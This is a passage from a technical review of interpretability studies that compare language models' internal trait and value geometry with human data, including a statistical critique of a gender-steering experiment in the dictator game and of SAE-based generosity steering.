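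The 0.66 somewhat overstates the match, because Hsu and colleagues chose each model's layer after seeing which matched best. When they instead used the layer nearest 60 percent of the way through each model, the correlation fell to 0.51 for Qwen 14B Instruct and 0.29 for Qwen 7B Instruct, but stayed the same for Llama 8B Instruct. They also tested other prompts on Qwen 14B Instruct, and the correlation was 0.48 without the questionnaires' names and 0.50 in the model's own chat format. These runs used only three random backgrounds and are less precise. All of these correlations are well above those of the base models.

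### Exaggerated correlations in the answers

Hsu and colleagues also tested how the same models fill in questionnaires. They put a student's real answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and had the model answer the other six as that student. They could then correlate, for example, the students' real loneliness scores with the life satisfaction scores the model predicted for them.

Finally, Hsu and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the model's correlations from the human ones. A slope of 1.5 means a difference of 0.2 between two human correlations corresponds to a difference of 0.3 in the model. They call a slope above 1 amplification. The slope was 0.52 for Qwen 0.5B Instruct and 1.53 for Qwen 14B Instruct.

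Some amplification is expected because people's answers contain noise. A student may misread a question or have a bad day, which weakens the correlations between questionnaires. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.8, a measured correlation of −0.4 becomes −0.5.

After this correction, Hsu and colleagues still found slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 for the models with at least 7 billion parameters when they compared the seven whole questionnaires. With all 16 subscales, however, the slopes were only 0.62 to 0.92. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to subscales with just two questions, whose reliability is hard to estimate. The slopes rose above 1.2 when they kept only the five most reliable subscales, but that left only ten pairs of subscales to compare. The nine subscales with a reliability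 of at least 0.70 gave an average slope of 0.94. Noise in the human data may therefore explain much of the amplification.

Models with a closer geometric match also tended to have steeper slopes. The correlation was 0.68 across the 14 versions, and controlling for size barely changed it. It was 0.90 among the instruct versions and 0.17 among the base versions, but each group has only seven models from two related families.

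### Readout attenuation

A small model might represent strong relations among traits but not express them in its answers. To test this, Hsu and colleagues recorded the activation just before each answer in nine of the models. They trained a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, to predict the student's real answer from this activation. They then calculated slopes from the probe's predictions in the same way as from the model's answers.

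The probe slopes ranged from 1.38 to 1.77, and the behavioural slopes from 0.52 to 1.53. Hsu and colleagues call the gap between a model's two slopes "readout attenuation". It was 0.95 for Qwen 0.5B Instruct and 0.24 for Qwen 14B Instruct. In their ICML abstract, they conclude that differences in output mainly reflect how the models read out their representations. They are more cautious in the full paper, where they use the term only as a name for the measured gap.

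The probe itself inflates the slope, which is one reason for caution. Hsu and colleagues generated scores for 272 artificial people with the same correlations as the students' scores, turned them into artificial activations and added noise. A perfect method would have returned a slope of 1, but the probe returned slopes between 1.03 and 1.56, with the highest values at the highest noise. The penalty probably makes predictions for different questions rely on the same few strong patterns in the activations, so the predictions correlate more than the real answers do.

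From these simulations, Hsu and colleagues estimated how much slope the method would produce by itself in each model. The estimate was 1.48 for Qwen 3B Instruct, above the measured slope of 1.38, and 1.11 for Qwen 14B Instruct, well below the measured 1.77. These estimates are rough because the researchers inferred each model's noise level from a different experiment.

The gap also depends on the form of the answers. The probe predicts fractional values such as 3.4, while the model has to choose a whole number. When Hsu and colleagues rounded the probe's predictions, the average slope fell from 1.60 to 0.71, below the behavioural average of 1.01. This gives little support to the idea that small models encode exaggerated relations that don't appear in their answers.

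The activations carry information about individual students. When Hsu and colleagues shuffled which activation belonged to which student in Llama 8B Instruct, the slope dropped from 1.70 to 0.25. But they say they have not shown that the directions mediate the answers. In one steering run on Llama 8B Instruct, directions from a regression shifted the answers in a pattern that weakly matched the human correlations (0.28, p = 0.009). The directions used for the geometric comparison gave only 0.14, which could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

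### Similar answers without the geometry

The most puzzling result is Qwen 14B Base's low Mantel correlation of 0.13, since its behavioural slope (1.28) and probe slope (1.70) are fairly close to those of the instruct version.

The measurement may work poorly on base models. The directions come from text that the model writes in character after reading 114 questionnaire answers, and a base model may drift out of character. The directions would then be noisy even if the model uses those answers well when it only has to produce a number.

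In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by extracting directions for 20 values, such as benevolence and achievement, from pairs of ready-made answers that they supplied. They compared the cosines between these directions with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which places compatible values side by side on a circle and conflicting ones opposite each other. For difference-in-means directions in Qwen3.5 9B, the correlation with the circle was 0.46 in the base version and 0.24 in the instruct version. Hsu and colleagues found the reverse pattern, but the two results do not directly contradict each other because the models and the standard of comparison differ. Together, they suggest that base models can have human-like geometry and that the extraction method strongly affects the results.

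Another possibility is that the two versions of Qwen 14B reach similar answers through different representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows mathematically that simple two-layer networks can compute similar functions with dissimilar representations, and dissimilar functions with similar ones. Networks that have to withstand noise in their weights have less freedom in which representations they use.

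Directions can also steer a model without being arranged like human values. Abootorabi and colleagues tested three methods that optimise a direction for its effect on the output. These directions steered the chosen value about as well as directions based on differences between activations, but their cosines did not correlate significantly with Schwartz's circle. The directions that matched the circle had more predictable side effects, as steering towards one value tended to favour compatible values and suppress opposing ones. The geometry may therefore matter more for an intervention's effects on other values than for whether it works. The p-values for the matches, which go below 10⁻¹³, overstate the evidence because they correspond to a test that treats all 190 pairs of values as independent.

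Even when a model's answers resemble people's, the answers alone can also show a different structure. *Machine Theory of Mind and How Large Language Models Mimic Human Mind Perception*, a 2026 preprint, reports how language models rated 16 agents, including a newborn, a robot, God and Coca-Cola, on whether they have 65 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or telling right from wrong. The ratings broadly resembled human judgements, but they separated the capacities less clearly and grouped some of them differently.

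The preprint describes this as "representational divergence", but it infers the structure from the ratings rather than measuring activations. The finding is therefore evidence that a model's answers can agree with people's overall but differ in how they vary together. Inconsistent answers may account for some of the blurring. According to the *Supporting Information for Machine Theory of Mind*, each question was repeated 178 times, and for 31 percent of the questions the ratings covered the whole scale from 0 to 7. Averaging such ratings gives a result closer to the middle of the scale.

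### The scale of each dimension

The toy model of generosity illustrated a more basic weakness of cosines. Stretching one axis changes the angles between vectors even if the next layer undoes the stretch. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves that this can make cosines arbitrary in a type of recommender system that scores a film for a user by taking the dot product of their vectors. Stretching the films' vectors along one axis and shrinking the users' vectors to match changes the cosines between films but leaves the scores unchanged. In one version of the model, a permissible rescaling makes the cosine between any two different films exactly zero.

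In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) changed the coordinates of the hidden layer in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, then adjusted the next layer to compensate. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* replies that the problem comes from training methods that leave the angles unconstrained, and that fixing the length of the vectors during training removes it. Steck and colleagues also attribute the problem to training rather than to cosine similarity itself. They expect deep networks to have similar problems, but their proof covers only linear models. The proof does not carry over exactly to Llama and Qwen, because each step in these models first rescales the whole activation to a standard size. Stretching one axis would change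 the rescaling factor differently for each input, and fixed weights in the next layer could not fully undo that change.

An accidental choice of scale is also more likely to hide a match with human data than to create one. The scaling problem therefore casts more doubt on the near-zero results for base models than on the 0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct. Researchers could test this by giving every dimension the same variance and recalculating the cosines.

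### Human patterns in the training text

Even a close and robust match could come from the models' training text, which is by and about people and often describes lonely people as unhappy.

Hsu and colleagues tested a narrow version of this explanation, in which the questions about two traits merely use similar words. Controlling for wording similarity lowered the Mantel correlation by less than 0.03 in every model. They acknowledge that this does not rule out broader associations learned from text. A model could have learned to associate loneliness with dissatisfaction even if the two questionnaires have no words in common.

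*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found an even closer match on a much larger set of traits. The human data are 77 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two traits correlate if characters who score high on one also score high on the other. Geng and colleagues extracted directions for 385 traits from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and obtained a Mantel correlation of 0.77 with the human data. The correlation was 0.71 when they excluded pairs of traits from the same cluster of near-synonyms.

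The directions match the human data on more than a single division into good and bad. Two axes account for 59 percent of the variation among the directions. One runs from knowledgeable and precise to ignorant and vague, and the other from warm to cold. Psychologists found similar axes in human impressions of personality in the 1960s.

The prompts, however, asked the model to play characters from the same set that the volunteers had rated, such as the cunning Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, so the model may have drawn on what it had read about them. On a subset of 220 traits, leaving out the names lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64, so the correlation depended only partly on the names.

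Geng and colleagues conclude that the structure is implicit in language and that any capable learner would learn it. If so, the match is evidence that the model has learned how people think traits go together. It does not show that the model uses this information as people do, and Geng and colleagues did not test whether the directions affect the model's answers.

### Changing the geometry during training

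Experiments can avoid familiar associations by using made-up words. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had people and models play a game with four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". The player learns whether to answer "left" or "right" to each word. Occasionally, all four answers reverse without warning. A player who learns each word separately has to relearn all four, but one who infers the reversal can get the other three right after a single mistake.

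Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if the player did better than chance on the first new word after the mistake. People showed inference more often than the models did. Zeng and Wang then trained a classifier on the models' activations to tell the two sets of rules apart, using two of the words, and tested it on the other two. It was right 85 percent of the time in sessions with inference and 75 percent in those without. They also subtracted each word's average activation under one set of rules from its average under the other, and measured how parallel the resulting directions were. The average cosine was 0.50 with inference and 0.41 without.

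They then trained the models to make such directions more parallel, without training them to predict the answers. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 percent. Changing only the lower layers had little effect, while changing the middle or higher layers had a large one. This is better causal evidence than a correlation between geometry and behaviour. But the training used the true rules, response and reward of each trial to decide which activations to compare, so the models may have improved because they learned to track the hidden rules, regardless of the angles between the directions. Training with the same labels but a different geometric goal would help separate these explanations.

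The comparison with people is looser because Zeng and Wang relied on an earlier study of neurons in the human hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, rather than recording brain activity themselves. They found a similar geometry in the models and the hippocampus when a word was present. Before the word appeared, the hippocampus encoded the current rules in this form mainly in sessions with inference, whereas the models did so strongly in both kinds of session. Zeng and Wang suggest this is because the models' input includes the full history of the game as text. The models' transcript also gave the correct response after every trial, while a person who made a mistake saw only a reward of $0.

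## Measuring and steering a gender persona in the dictator game

A match between a model's geometry and human data does not show that any one direction affects the model's choices. In a February 2026 article in *Sociological Methodology*, Ma tested this for one variable, the persona's gender. He extracted a gender direction from Llama 3.1 8B, calculated how far it points towards giving, and added the result to the model's activations while it played the dictator game. He concludes that this can substantially alter how gender relates to giving. But his published numbers look much like what he would have found by repeating the experiment 1,891 times without any intervention.

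### The baseline experiment

Each prompt sets four variables at random. The persona is male or female and between 20 and 60 years old. The other player is a stranger whom the persona either will or will not meet after the game. Under the "give" instructions, the model can transfer between $0 and $20 to the other player. Under the "take" instructions, it can also take up to $20.

The prompt also asks the model to calculate how much each player ends up with. Ma ran 1,000 trials and kept the 571 in which the model calculated this correctly. The model gave $10 in 371 of these trials and nothing in the other 200. It never took money in any of the 571, even when the instructions allowed it.

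The arithmetic check removed more trials with the take instructions than with the give instructions. The supplement to the preprint, *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025), lists 334 usable give trials and 237 usable take trials, although random assignment should have put about 500 in each group. Sums with negative transfers may be harder for the model. The results therefore describe the trials in which the model got the arithmetic right, which are not a random sample of all trials.

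A logistic regression on the usable trials estimates how each variable changes the odds that the model gives anything:

| Variable | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Give instructions | 1.059 | 0.696 to 1.423 |
| Will meet the stranger | 0.815 | 0.439 to 1.192 |
| Female persona | 0.211 | −0.153 to 0.575 |
| Age, per year | 0.001 | −0.015 to 0.017 |

The coefficients are differences in log odds. The give instructions multiply the odds of a gift by e^1.059, or 2.88, compared with the take instructions. If the model gave in half of the trials with the take instructions (odds of 1), it would give in 74 percent of those with the give instructions. The coefficient for a female persona would raise a rate of 60 percent to 65 percent, but its interval includes zero (p = 0.256), so the baseline doesn't show whether gender matters.

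The regression also has an intercept of 0.640, from which Ma concludes that the model is prosocial by default. This number doesn't fit the others. If the variables are coded as 0 and 1, it implies that the model gave in about 84 percent of trials, but the model actually gave in 65 percent. In a logistic regression with an intercept, the average predicted rate always equals the observed rate. An intercept of −0.640 would bring the predicted rate close to 65 percent, so a minus sign may be missing, or Ma may have coded the variables differently, but the gender coefficient is unaffected.

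### From a gender direction to an injected vector

At each layer, Ma calculates difference-in-means directions for gender (v_gender), the instructions and the meeting. For age (v_age), he compares the oldest tenth of personas with the youngest tenth.

He then removes the overlap between these directions, in case the model associates "female" with "younger", for example. To control gender for age, he subtracts the part of the gender direction that lies along the age direction:

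v_gender|age = v_gender − (v_gender · v_age / |v_age|²) v_age

Suppose activations have only two numbers, the gender direction is (3, 1), and the age direction is (1, 2). Their dot product is 5 and the squared length of the age direction is also 5, so the formula subtracts (1, 2) once. This leaves (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the age direction. Ma does this for all the other variables and calls the result the partial steering vector.

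Lastly, he projects the partial gender direction onto the decision direction (v_decision), the difference in means between gifts of $10 and $0:

Proj(v) = (v · v_decision / |v_decision|²) v_decision

If the decision direction is (4, 3), its squared length is 25 and its dot product with (2, −1) is 5, so the projection is 0.2 × (4, 3) = (0.8, 0.6). Ma injects only this projection because the rest of the partial direction might change the style of the answer or the reasons given for it, rather than the amount.

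Before injecting anything, Ma compared each variable's direction with the decision direction at each layer. The cosine similarity was close to 1 for the instructions and between 0.25 and 0.75 for gender. For the meeting, it was low in the early layers and rose later. For age, it was high in the first two layers and then dropped sharply. After Ma removed the overlap between variables, however, only the instructions still had a sizeable dot product with the decision direction. He calls the effect of gender by this measure minuscule.

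The dot products grew from layer to layer. Ma interprets this as accumulating influence, but the growth could also come from activation vectors, which generally get longer in later layers of transformers. Dividing by the squared length of the decision direction, as the projection formula does, would make the layers easier to compare.

### The 1,891 steered runs

During a steered run, Ma adds the projection to the activation r at one layer, multiplied by a strength α:

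r_new = r + α × Proj(v_gender|others)

He used 31 layers, all but the last, and 61 strengths between −30 and 30. He ran a separate 1,000 trials for each of the 1,891 combinations and repeated the regression on each combination's usable trials.

The coefficient for a female persona was statistically significant in 320 runs (16.9 percent). It was positive in 315 of those, ranging from 0.32 to 0.66. The correlation between the injection strength α and the coefficient was below 0.05 in absolute value, and most of the significant coefficients were positive even when α was negative. If the injection had worked as intended, the coefficient should have risen with α and fallen when α was negative.

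Ma acknowledges that the results have no clear pattern, and suggests that the model's representations interact in ways his framework doesn't capture. He still takes the significant coefficients as evidence that many of the injections worked. He adds that researchers can choose an injection that produces the effect size they want, because the coefficients cover a continuous range.

Ma also checked whether the injections changed the coefficients of the other variables. In 284 of the 320 significant runs, they affected only the gender coefficient. The coefficients for age and the instructions rarely changed significantly, while the meeting coefficient changed more often. Ma connects the changes in the meeting coefficient with studies in which women's generosity depended more on social distance than men's, and suggests that the model may have learned this pattern.

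Ma claims only what he calls internal representational validity, meaning that the model encodes a concept as a direction that affects its computations. He does not claim that the directions correspond to anything in human thought or behaviour, which would require a separate comparison with people. The study's evidence for even the internal claim is thin. Steering can work in such games, though. The vector that Zhang and colleagues derived from the dictator game raises or lowers gifts depending on its sign, and Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, also shifted choices with vectors for traits such as altruism.

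There are several reasons to think Ma's injections had little or no effect on the gender coefficient. The arguments and calculations below rely on his formulas and published figures but are not his.

### Nothing in the injected vector is specific to gender

Projecting any vector onto the decision direction gives a multiple of that direction. In the two-number example, the gender projection is (0.8, 0.6). The age direction, after controlling for gender, is (−0.5, 1.5), and its projection is (0.4, 0.3). Injecting the age projection at strength 2 would therefore add the same vector as injecting the gender projection at strength 1.

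A "gender" injection mostly moves the activation towards or away from the "give" instructions, because the decision direction in Ma's data is almost parallel to the direction for the instructions. Ma writes that the injection remains specific to gender and doesn't push the activations along the directions of other variables. That would reasonably describe the partial direction, but the projection undoes the separation.

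The injection is also the same for every persona, which would be a problem even with a pure gender direction, because the gender coefficient measures the difference between female and male personas. Suppose the model gives in 60 percent of trials with male personas and 65 percent with female ones, a difference of 0.21 in log odds. If an injection adds 1 to the log odds in every trial, the rates rise to 80 and 83 percent, but the difference in log odds is still 0.21. The coefficient changes only if the injection affects the two groups differently.

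Adding a constant vector with a positive α moves female and male personas the same distance in the same direction, so the gap between them stays the same. Ma describes this as amplifying the representation of gender, but widening the gap would require adding the gender direction for female personas and subtracting it for male ones.

His injections should therefore most directly affect the overall share of trials with a gift. The article and its supplement report the coefficients, the number of usable trials and the regression's fit for the steered runs, but not this share.

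Any effect on overall giving was probably small too, because the injected vectors were very short. Graphs in Ma's preprint show that in the last layers, after the overlap is removed, the dot product with the decision direction is about 10 for the instructions and on the order of 0.01 for gender. Even at strength 30, the gender injection is only about 3 percent as long as the projection for the instructions (30 × 0.01 / 10). If a full change of instructions adds 1.059 to the log odds of a gift, 3 percent of it adds about 0.03, which would raise the share of gifts from 65.0 to 65.7 percent. That increase is smaller than the sampling error of the share in a single run, which is almost 2 percentage points.

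The method itself makes the vector short. Ma first removes the part of the gender direction that lies along the instructions, then keeps only the part that lies along the decision. When the instruction and decision directions are almost parallel, the second step removes nearly everything left after the first. If the cosine between them is 0.99, at most 14 percent of the partial direction's length can remain.

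Ma mentions earlier work in which strengths above about 15 could make a model produce nonsense. His model shows no sign of this at strengths up to 30, as would be expected if the vectors were tiny. The strength multiplies the vector, so we can't tell how large a change a strength of 30 makes without knowing the vector's length.

### What went into the decision direction

The experiment assigned gender, age, instructions and meeting at random, but the model chose the amounts. The trials in which it gave $10 therefore also differ in other ways from those in which it gave nothing.

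The baseline provides an estimate of this imbalance. With 334 usable trials under the give instructions and 237 under the take instructions, a coefficient of 1.059 implies that the model gave $10 in about 75 percent of the give trials and 51 percent of the take trials. The give instructions therefore account for about 67 percent of the trials with a gift and 42 percent of those without one. When Ma subtracts one group's average from the other's, the result contains about a quarter of the direction for the instructions, simply because the two groups contain different proportions of give and take prompts.

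That can be enough to produce a cosine near 1. Suppose the direction for the instructions is (10, 0) and a purely decision-related difference is (0, 0.5). The first is much larger because two sets of instructions with different rules produce very different activations. A quarter of the first plus all of the second is (2.5, 0.5), whose cosine with the direction for the instructions is 0.98. Ma takes the high cosine to mean that the instructions have a dominant influence on the decision, but it would be high even if most of the difference between the two sets of activations had no effect on the gift. The cosine therefore adds little to the regression, which does show that the instructions matter.

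The problem is more serious if Ma recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, as many studies do. Identical prompts then produce identical activations, whether the program goes on to pick $10 or $0. The experiment has only about 320 different prompts, so the decision direction can only reflect which of them were more common in each group. It would mix the directions for the instructions, the meeting, gender and age, and any interactions between them. That mixture could still include whatever makes a gift more likely, but it would also include everything else that differs between the prompts. If the activations come from later tokens, the direction also reflects the difference between having written "10" and "0".

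Random assignment doesn't fully isolate the gender direction either, because the other variables average out only approximately. Among 571 trials divided evenly by gender, the share with the give instructions typically differs by about 4 percentage points between female and male personas. Four percent of a very long vector can be as long as the gender direction, so part of the moderate cosine between gender and the decision may come from this imbalance. Ma's removal of overlap guards against this, but it also removes any real connection between the two variables in the model. Regressing the activations on all four variables at once would correct the imbalance and keep that connection.

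The gradient is a better starting point for the decision. It is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the probability of a gift fastest. In Ma's approximation, an injection changes the decision by α times the dot product of the gradient and the injected vector. He doesn't calculate the gradient, so it is unknown how closely his decision direction aligns with it.

### Results to expect from injections that do nothing

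If the injections had no effect, each steered run would repeat the baseline with new random draws. The 95 percent interval for the gender coefficient is 0.728 wide, so the standard error is 0.728 / 3.92 = 0.186. An estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, or 0.364, from zero.

If the true coefficient were the baseline estimate, 0.211, random variation would push the estimate above 0.364 in 20.5 percent of runs and below −0.364 in 0.1 percent. About 390 of the 1,891 runs would then be significant, all but two of them positive. Ma found 320 significant results, five of them negative. A true coefficient of 0.184 would give 315 significant positive results, the same number Ma found, and three negative ones.

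The expected number of significant results depends heavily on the true coefficient, which the baseline leaves quite uncertain, so the count alone can't prove that the injections did nothing. But the 320 significant results are not evidence of steering. Most of them are positive, which would happen at any injection strength, including zero, if female personas give slightly more.

Ma tests whether each coefficient differs from zero, but showing that the injection changed a coefficient requires comparing it with the baseline. None of the 315 positive coefficients differs significantly from the baseline at the 5 percent level. The largest, 0.66, exceeds the baseline by 0.45, or about 1.7 standard errors of the difference.

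The near-zero correlation between strength and the gender coefficient limits how large a consistent effect could be. The strengths have a standard deviation of 17.6, and sampling error alone would give the coefficients a standard deviation of about 0.18. A correlation of 0.05 would then mean that the gender coefficient changes by about 0.015 between strengths 0 and 30. But effects with opposite signs could cancel out when Ma pools all the layers, because the gender projection seems to point towards giving at some layers and away from it at others. Separate correlations for each layer would show whether that happened.

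If the injections had no effect, around five coefficients should have exceeded 0.66 by chance in 1,891 independent runs, but none did. Effective injections would have spread the coefficients more widely than chance, so this shortfall isn't evidence that the injections worked.

The number of usable trials also varied about as much as chance alone would produce. Across the steered runs, it averaged 615.47 with a standard deviation of 15.33. If every trial had the same 61.5 percent chance of passing the arithmetic check, the standard deviation would be √(1,000 × 0.615 × 0.385), or about 15.4. The pass rate can therefore have differed only slightly between layers or strengths. If it had varied among the 1,891 combinations with a standard deviation of just one percentage point, the standard deviation of the number of usable trials would have been about 18.3.

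This undermines Ma's suggestion that researchers can choose an injection for its effect size. Suppose someone wanted a gender coefficient of 0.40 to match human data. With a true coefficient of about 0.18 and no effect from steering, around 40 of the 1,891 runs would land within 0.01 of 0.40 by chance. Repeating any of those runs would probably give a coefficient closer to 0.18. Ma's guidelines recommend choosing the manipulations that agree best with human benchmarks, so a researcher who follows them could easily mistake a chance result for an effect of the injection unless they test it again on new trials.

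The steered runs contain more than a million usable trials. If they are treated as repetitions of the baseline, the number of positive results is hard to explain unless gender makes some difference to the model's behaviour. A true coefficient of about 0.18 would mean, for example, that the model gives in 60 percent of trials with male personas and 64 percent with female ones. The baseline was too small to detect a difference of that size.

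### An unusual baseline

The baseline had 571 usable trials, 2.9 standard deviations below the average of the steered runs. Ma proposes that the injections nudge the model towards a clearer decision, which helps it keep to the format and do the arithmetic correctly. But for this to explain the gap, the injections would have to help equally at every layer, whether they pushed towards giving or away from it. The 61 evenly spaced strengths from −30 to 30 also include zero, so 31 of the steered runs had no injection and should behave exactly like the baseline.

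Neither the article nor the supplement reports the zero-strength runs separately, but the lowest number of usable trials in any steered run was 571, the same as in the baseline. If 571 were the normal result without an injection, about half of the 31 zero-strength runs should have fallen below it, but none did. The baseline was therefore either a rare low result, expected about once in 500 runs, or different from the steered runs in some other way. Ma released separate scripts for the baseline and the steering experiment, so their settings may have differed.

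The coefficient for meeting the stranger is also unusual. The supplement plots the baseline coefficient minus the steered one on a scale from −0.007 to 1.067, so the steered coefficients must lie between about −0.25 and 0.82. Practically none of them exceeds the baseline's 0.815. Sampling error around a true value near 0.3 would produce about this wide a range. The frequent "changes" in this coefficient may therefore come from an unusually high baseline. If so, they are not evidence that the model has learned how gender and social distance interact in people.

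A high baseline coefficient would also help explain why the regression fitted the steered runs less well. Its pseudo-R², a measure of how much the variables explain, fell from 0.077 in the baseline to an average of 0.050 in the steered runs. The injection gives all 1,000 trials in a run the same extra push, so it can't add unexplained differences between them. Ma nevertheless attributes the drop to this push, which the regression doesn't record.

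### An experiment that could settle the question

Ma's supplement has no random-vector control to show how often an arbitrary injection of the same size gives similar results. A better experiment would add the full gender direction for female personas and subtract it for male ones, then do the same with several random directions of equal length. All conditions, including zero strength, would run on the same script. If the gender direction influences giving, the gender coefficient should change steadily with injection strength, and more than it does with the random directions. If the random directions have similar effects, the change has little to do with gender.

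A separate condition could add the decision direction to every trial. Its main outcome would be the overall share of gifts, which should rise at positive strengths and fall at negative ones.

Neither condition would show that the model normally relies on the gender direction. To test this, a researcher could remove the difference between female and male personas along that direction and check whether the coefficient of about 0.18 shrinks towards zero, again using the removal of random directions as a comparison.

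These experiments need fewer conditions and more trials in each. At Ma's rate of usable answers, detecting a change of 0.1 in the gender coefficient with 80 percent probability would take about 50,000 trials per condition. His 1.9 million trials would have been enough for 37 such conditions. If the prompt asked the model to state the amount first, a researcher could read the probability of each amount instead of sampling answers, as Zhang and colleagues do. One pass through the roughly 320 prompts would then give the average effect of an injection without sampling noise, and a run with zero injection strength would have to match the baseline exactly.

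## Steering generosity and risk-taking across economic games

Zhang and colleagues studied the same Llama model as Ma, in the same game, and got much clearer results. Their steering vector even shifts choices in games that weren't used to build it. Sun and Zhang report similar control over a Qwen model, and Fan and colleagues report it over a Llama model almost nine times as large. These experiments leave little doubt that changing a model's activations can change its economic choices. It is harder to tell whether the altered components also produce the choices models make without intervention.

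### Features that separate "generous" from "selfish"

The two main prompts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are identical except that one begins "You are a generous decision maker" and the other "You are a selfish decision maker". Both ask the model to divide $100 and reply with a whole number only. The model gave an average of 49.1 percent with the generous prompt, 22.1 percent with the selfish one and 46.4 percent with a neutral prompt that contained neither word. The word "selfish" therefore accounts for nine-tenths of the difference between the generous and selfish prompts, so the features that separate them may have more to do with selfishness than with altruism.

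To find these features, they subtracted the selfish activation from the generous one at every layer and took the dot product of the difference with each SAE feature's direction. They repeated this for eight variants of the prompts, which used other sums of money or synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only the features that ranked among the 1,000 strongest in their layer for all nine pairs, with the same sign each time. From these they selected the 2,048 with the largest average scores, most of which were in the middle layers.

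Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and Zhang and colleagues used this distinction to sort the features. They took 90 benchmark questions that call for a quick judgement, such as whether a film review is positive, and 90 that need several steps, such as school arithmetic. They scored each feature by how many questions of each kind it was active on. For example, a feature active on 40 multi-step questions and 10 quick ones scores (40 − 10) / (40 + 10) = 0.6. They dropped features that were rarely active on either set and ranked the rest by score. The top third became the System 2 features (328) and the bottom third the System 1 features (327).

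The labels therefore show which benchmark questions activate a feature, and Zhang and colleagues say that they do not imply human-like dual-process thinking. The split itself is not evidence of two kinds of thinking either, because cutting a ranking into thirds always produces two groups of this size, even if the features form no natural groups. The multi-step questions also tend to contain more numbers than the quick ones, so some System 2 features may respond to quantities rather than to deliberation. And since the model replied with a bare number, all the features were computed in the same pass through the layers, with no extra processing time for System 2 features. Zhang and colleagues still suggest that the concentration of fairness-related features in System 2 fits theories in which people need self-control to be generous, but this comparison relies on the dual-process reading of the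 labels that they disclaim.

### How much of the persona's effect the features carry

In the patching test, the researchers ran the generous prompt but set selected features to the strengths they had under the selfish prompt. Average giving fell by 10.3 percentage points when they patched the System 2 features, 1.0 with the System 1 features, and 0.6 with an equally large random sample of unclassified features. The reverse patch raised giving under the selfish prompt, with a similar pattern across the three sets of features.

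Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that the features are causally effective, but it also tests how much of the persona's effect they mediate. Changing the persona from selfish to generous normally raises giving by 27.0 points. Holding the System 2 features at their selfish values reduces the increase to 16.7 points, so about 38 percent of the persona's effect depends on them. This is better evidence than any steering result in these games, but it covers only the effect of changing one word and does not explain why the model gives 46.4 percent when the prompt assigns no persona.

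Some of the features may also carry a decision made in earlier layers. The logit lens multiplies a feature's direction by the output layer to show which tokens the feature makes more likely. One System 2 feature in layer 28 mainly promotes "zero" and "0", and another in layer 23 promotes "split" and "50". If such features account for most of the 10.3 points, the patch shows where the model stores its answer rather than how it weighs the other player's interests. Patching a few layers at a time would help distinguish these possibilities.

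The random control is useful but lenient, because it matches the number of features but not how much their activations change. The published counts imply that roughly three-quarters of the unclassified features lack a label because they were rarely active on the benchmarks, and their activations may also differ less between the two prompts.

### One vector in several games

Patching requires a matched pair of prompts. To steer the model on the neutral prompt alone, Zhang and colleagues built a vector for each layer by multiplying each classified feature's direction by the difference in its activation between the paired prompts, then summing the results. They added this vector to the model's activations as it answered. Positive multiples of the vector moved gifts towards an equal split, and negative multiples moved them towards zero.

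The same vector also changed the model's choices in other games. As the investor in the trust game, the model sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent when the researchers added the vector and 2.8 percent when they subtracted it. Contributions in the public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game rose and fell in the same way. The researchers consider this consistent with the model reusing some internal representations in different games.

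Those representations may not be about altruism. In the ultimatum game, positive steering also raised the smallest offer that the model would accept as responder. Concern for the other player gives no reason to demand more, since a rejection leaves both with nothing. A preference for equal splits better explains the higher demand, as does a tendency to name half of whatever sum the prompt mentions. Positive steering also raised gifts in another version of the dictator game, where the recipient got $4 for each dollar given, although a gift of only $20 would have made the payoffs equal.

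As a placebo test, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball, so the ball costs $1, not $2. Steering barely changed the answers, so the vector does not shift all numerical output.

But steering is less likely to change an answer the model is already confident in. Suppose the vector multiplies the odds of the token "50" by 20. In a game where "50" starts with a probability of 20 percent, it rises to 83 percent. In a puzzle where it starts at 0.01 percent, it rises only to 0.2 percent, so the vector seems to have no effect on the placebo. A stricter placebo would use a question unrelated to sharing, where the model is unsure which number between 0 and 100 to give.

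### When choices and justifications come apart

Sun and Zhang built their altruism vector from moral dilemmas instead of games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers. Qwen 2.5 7B answered each one under five instructions to put others first and five to put self-interest first. GPT-4.1-mini rated the altruism of every answer from 0 to 100, and Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish answer scored below 50. The vector is the difference between Qwen's mean activations for the two kinds of answer at layer 20 of 28.

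Adding three times this vector raised the average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55. Subtracting it had weaker effects, and subtracting more than twice the vector raised offers in the dictator and ultimatum games instead of lowering them. Without steering, instructions to be altruistic moved the activations along the vector, but instructions to be selfish left them roughly where they were with no instruction. Subtracting the vector may therefore push the activations into a region that selfish prompts do not reach. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line.

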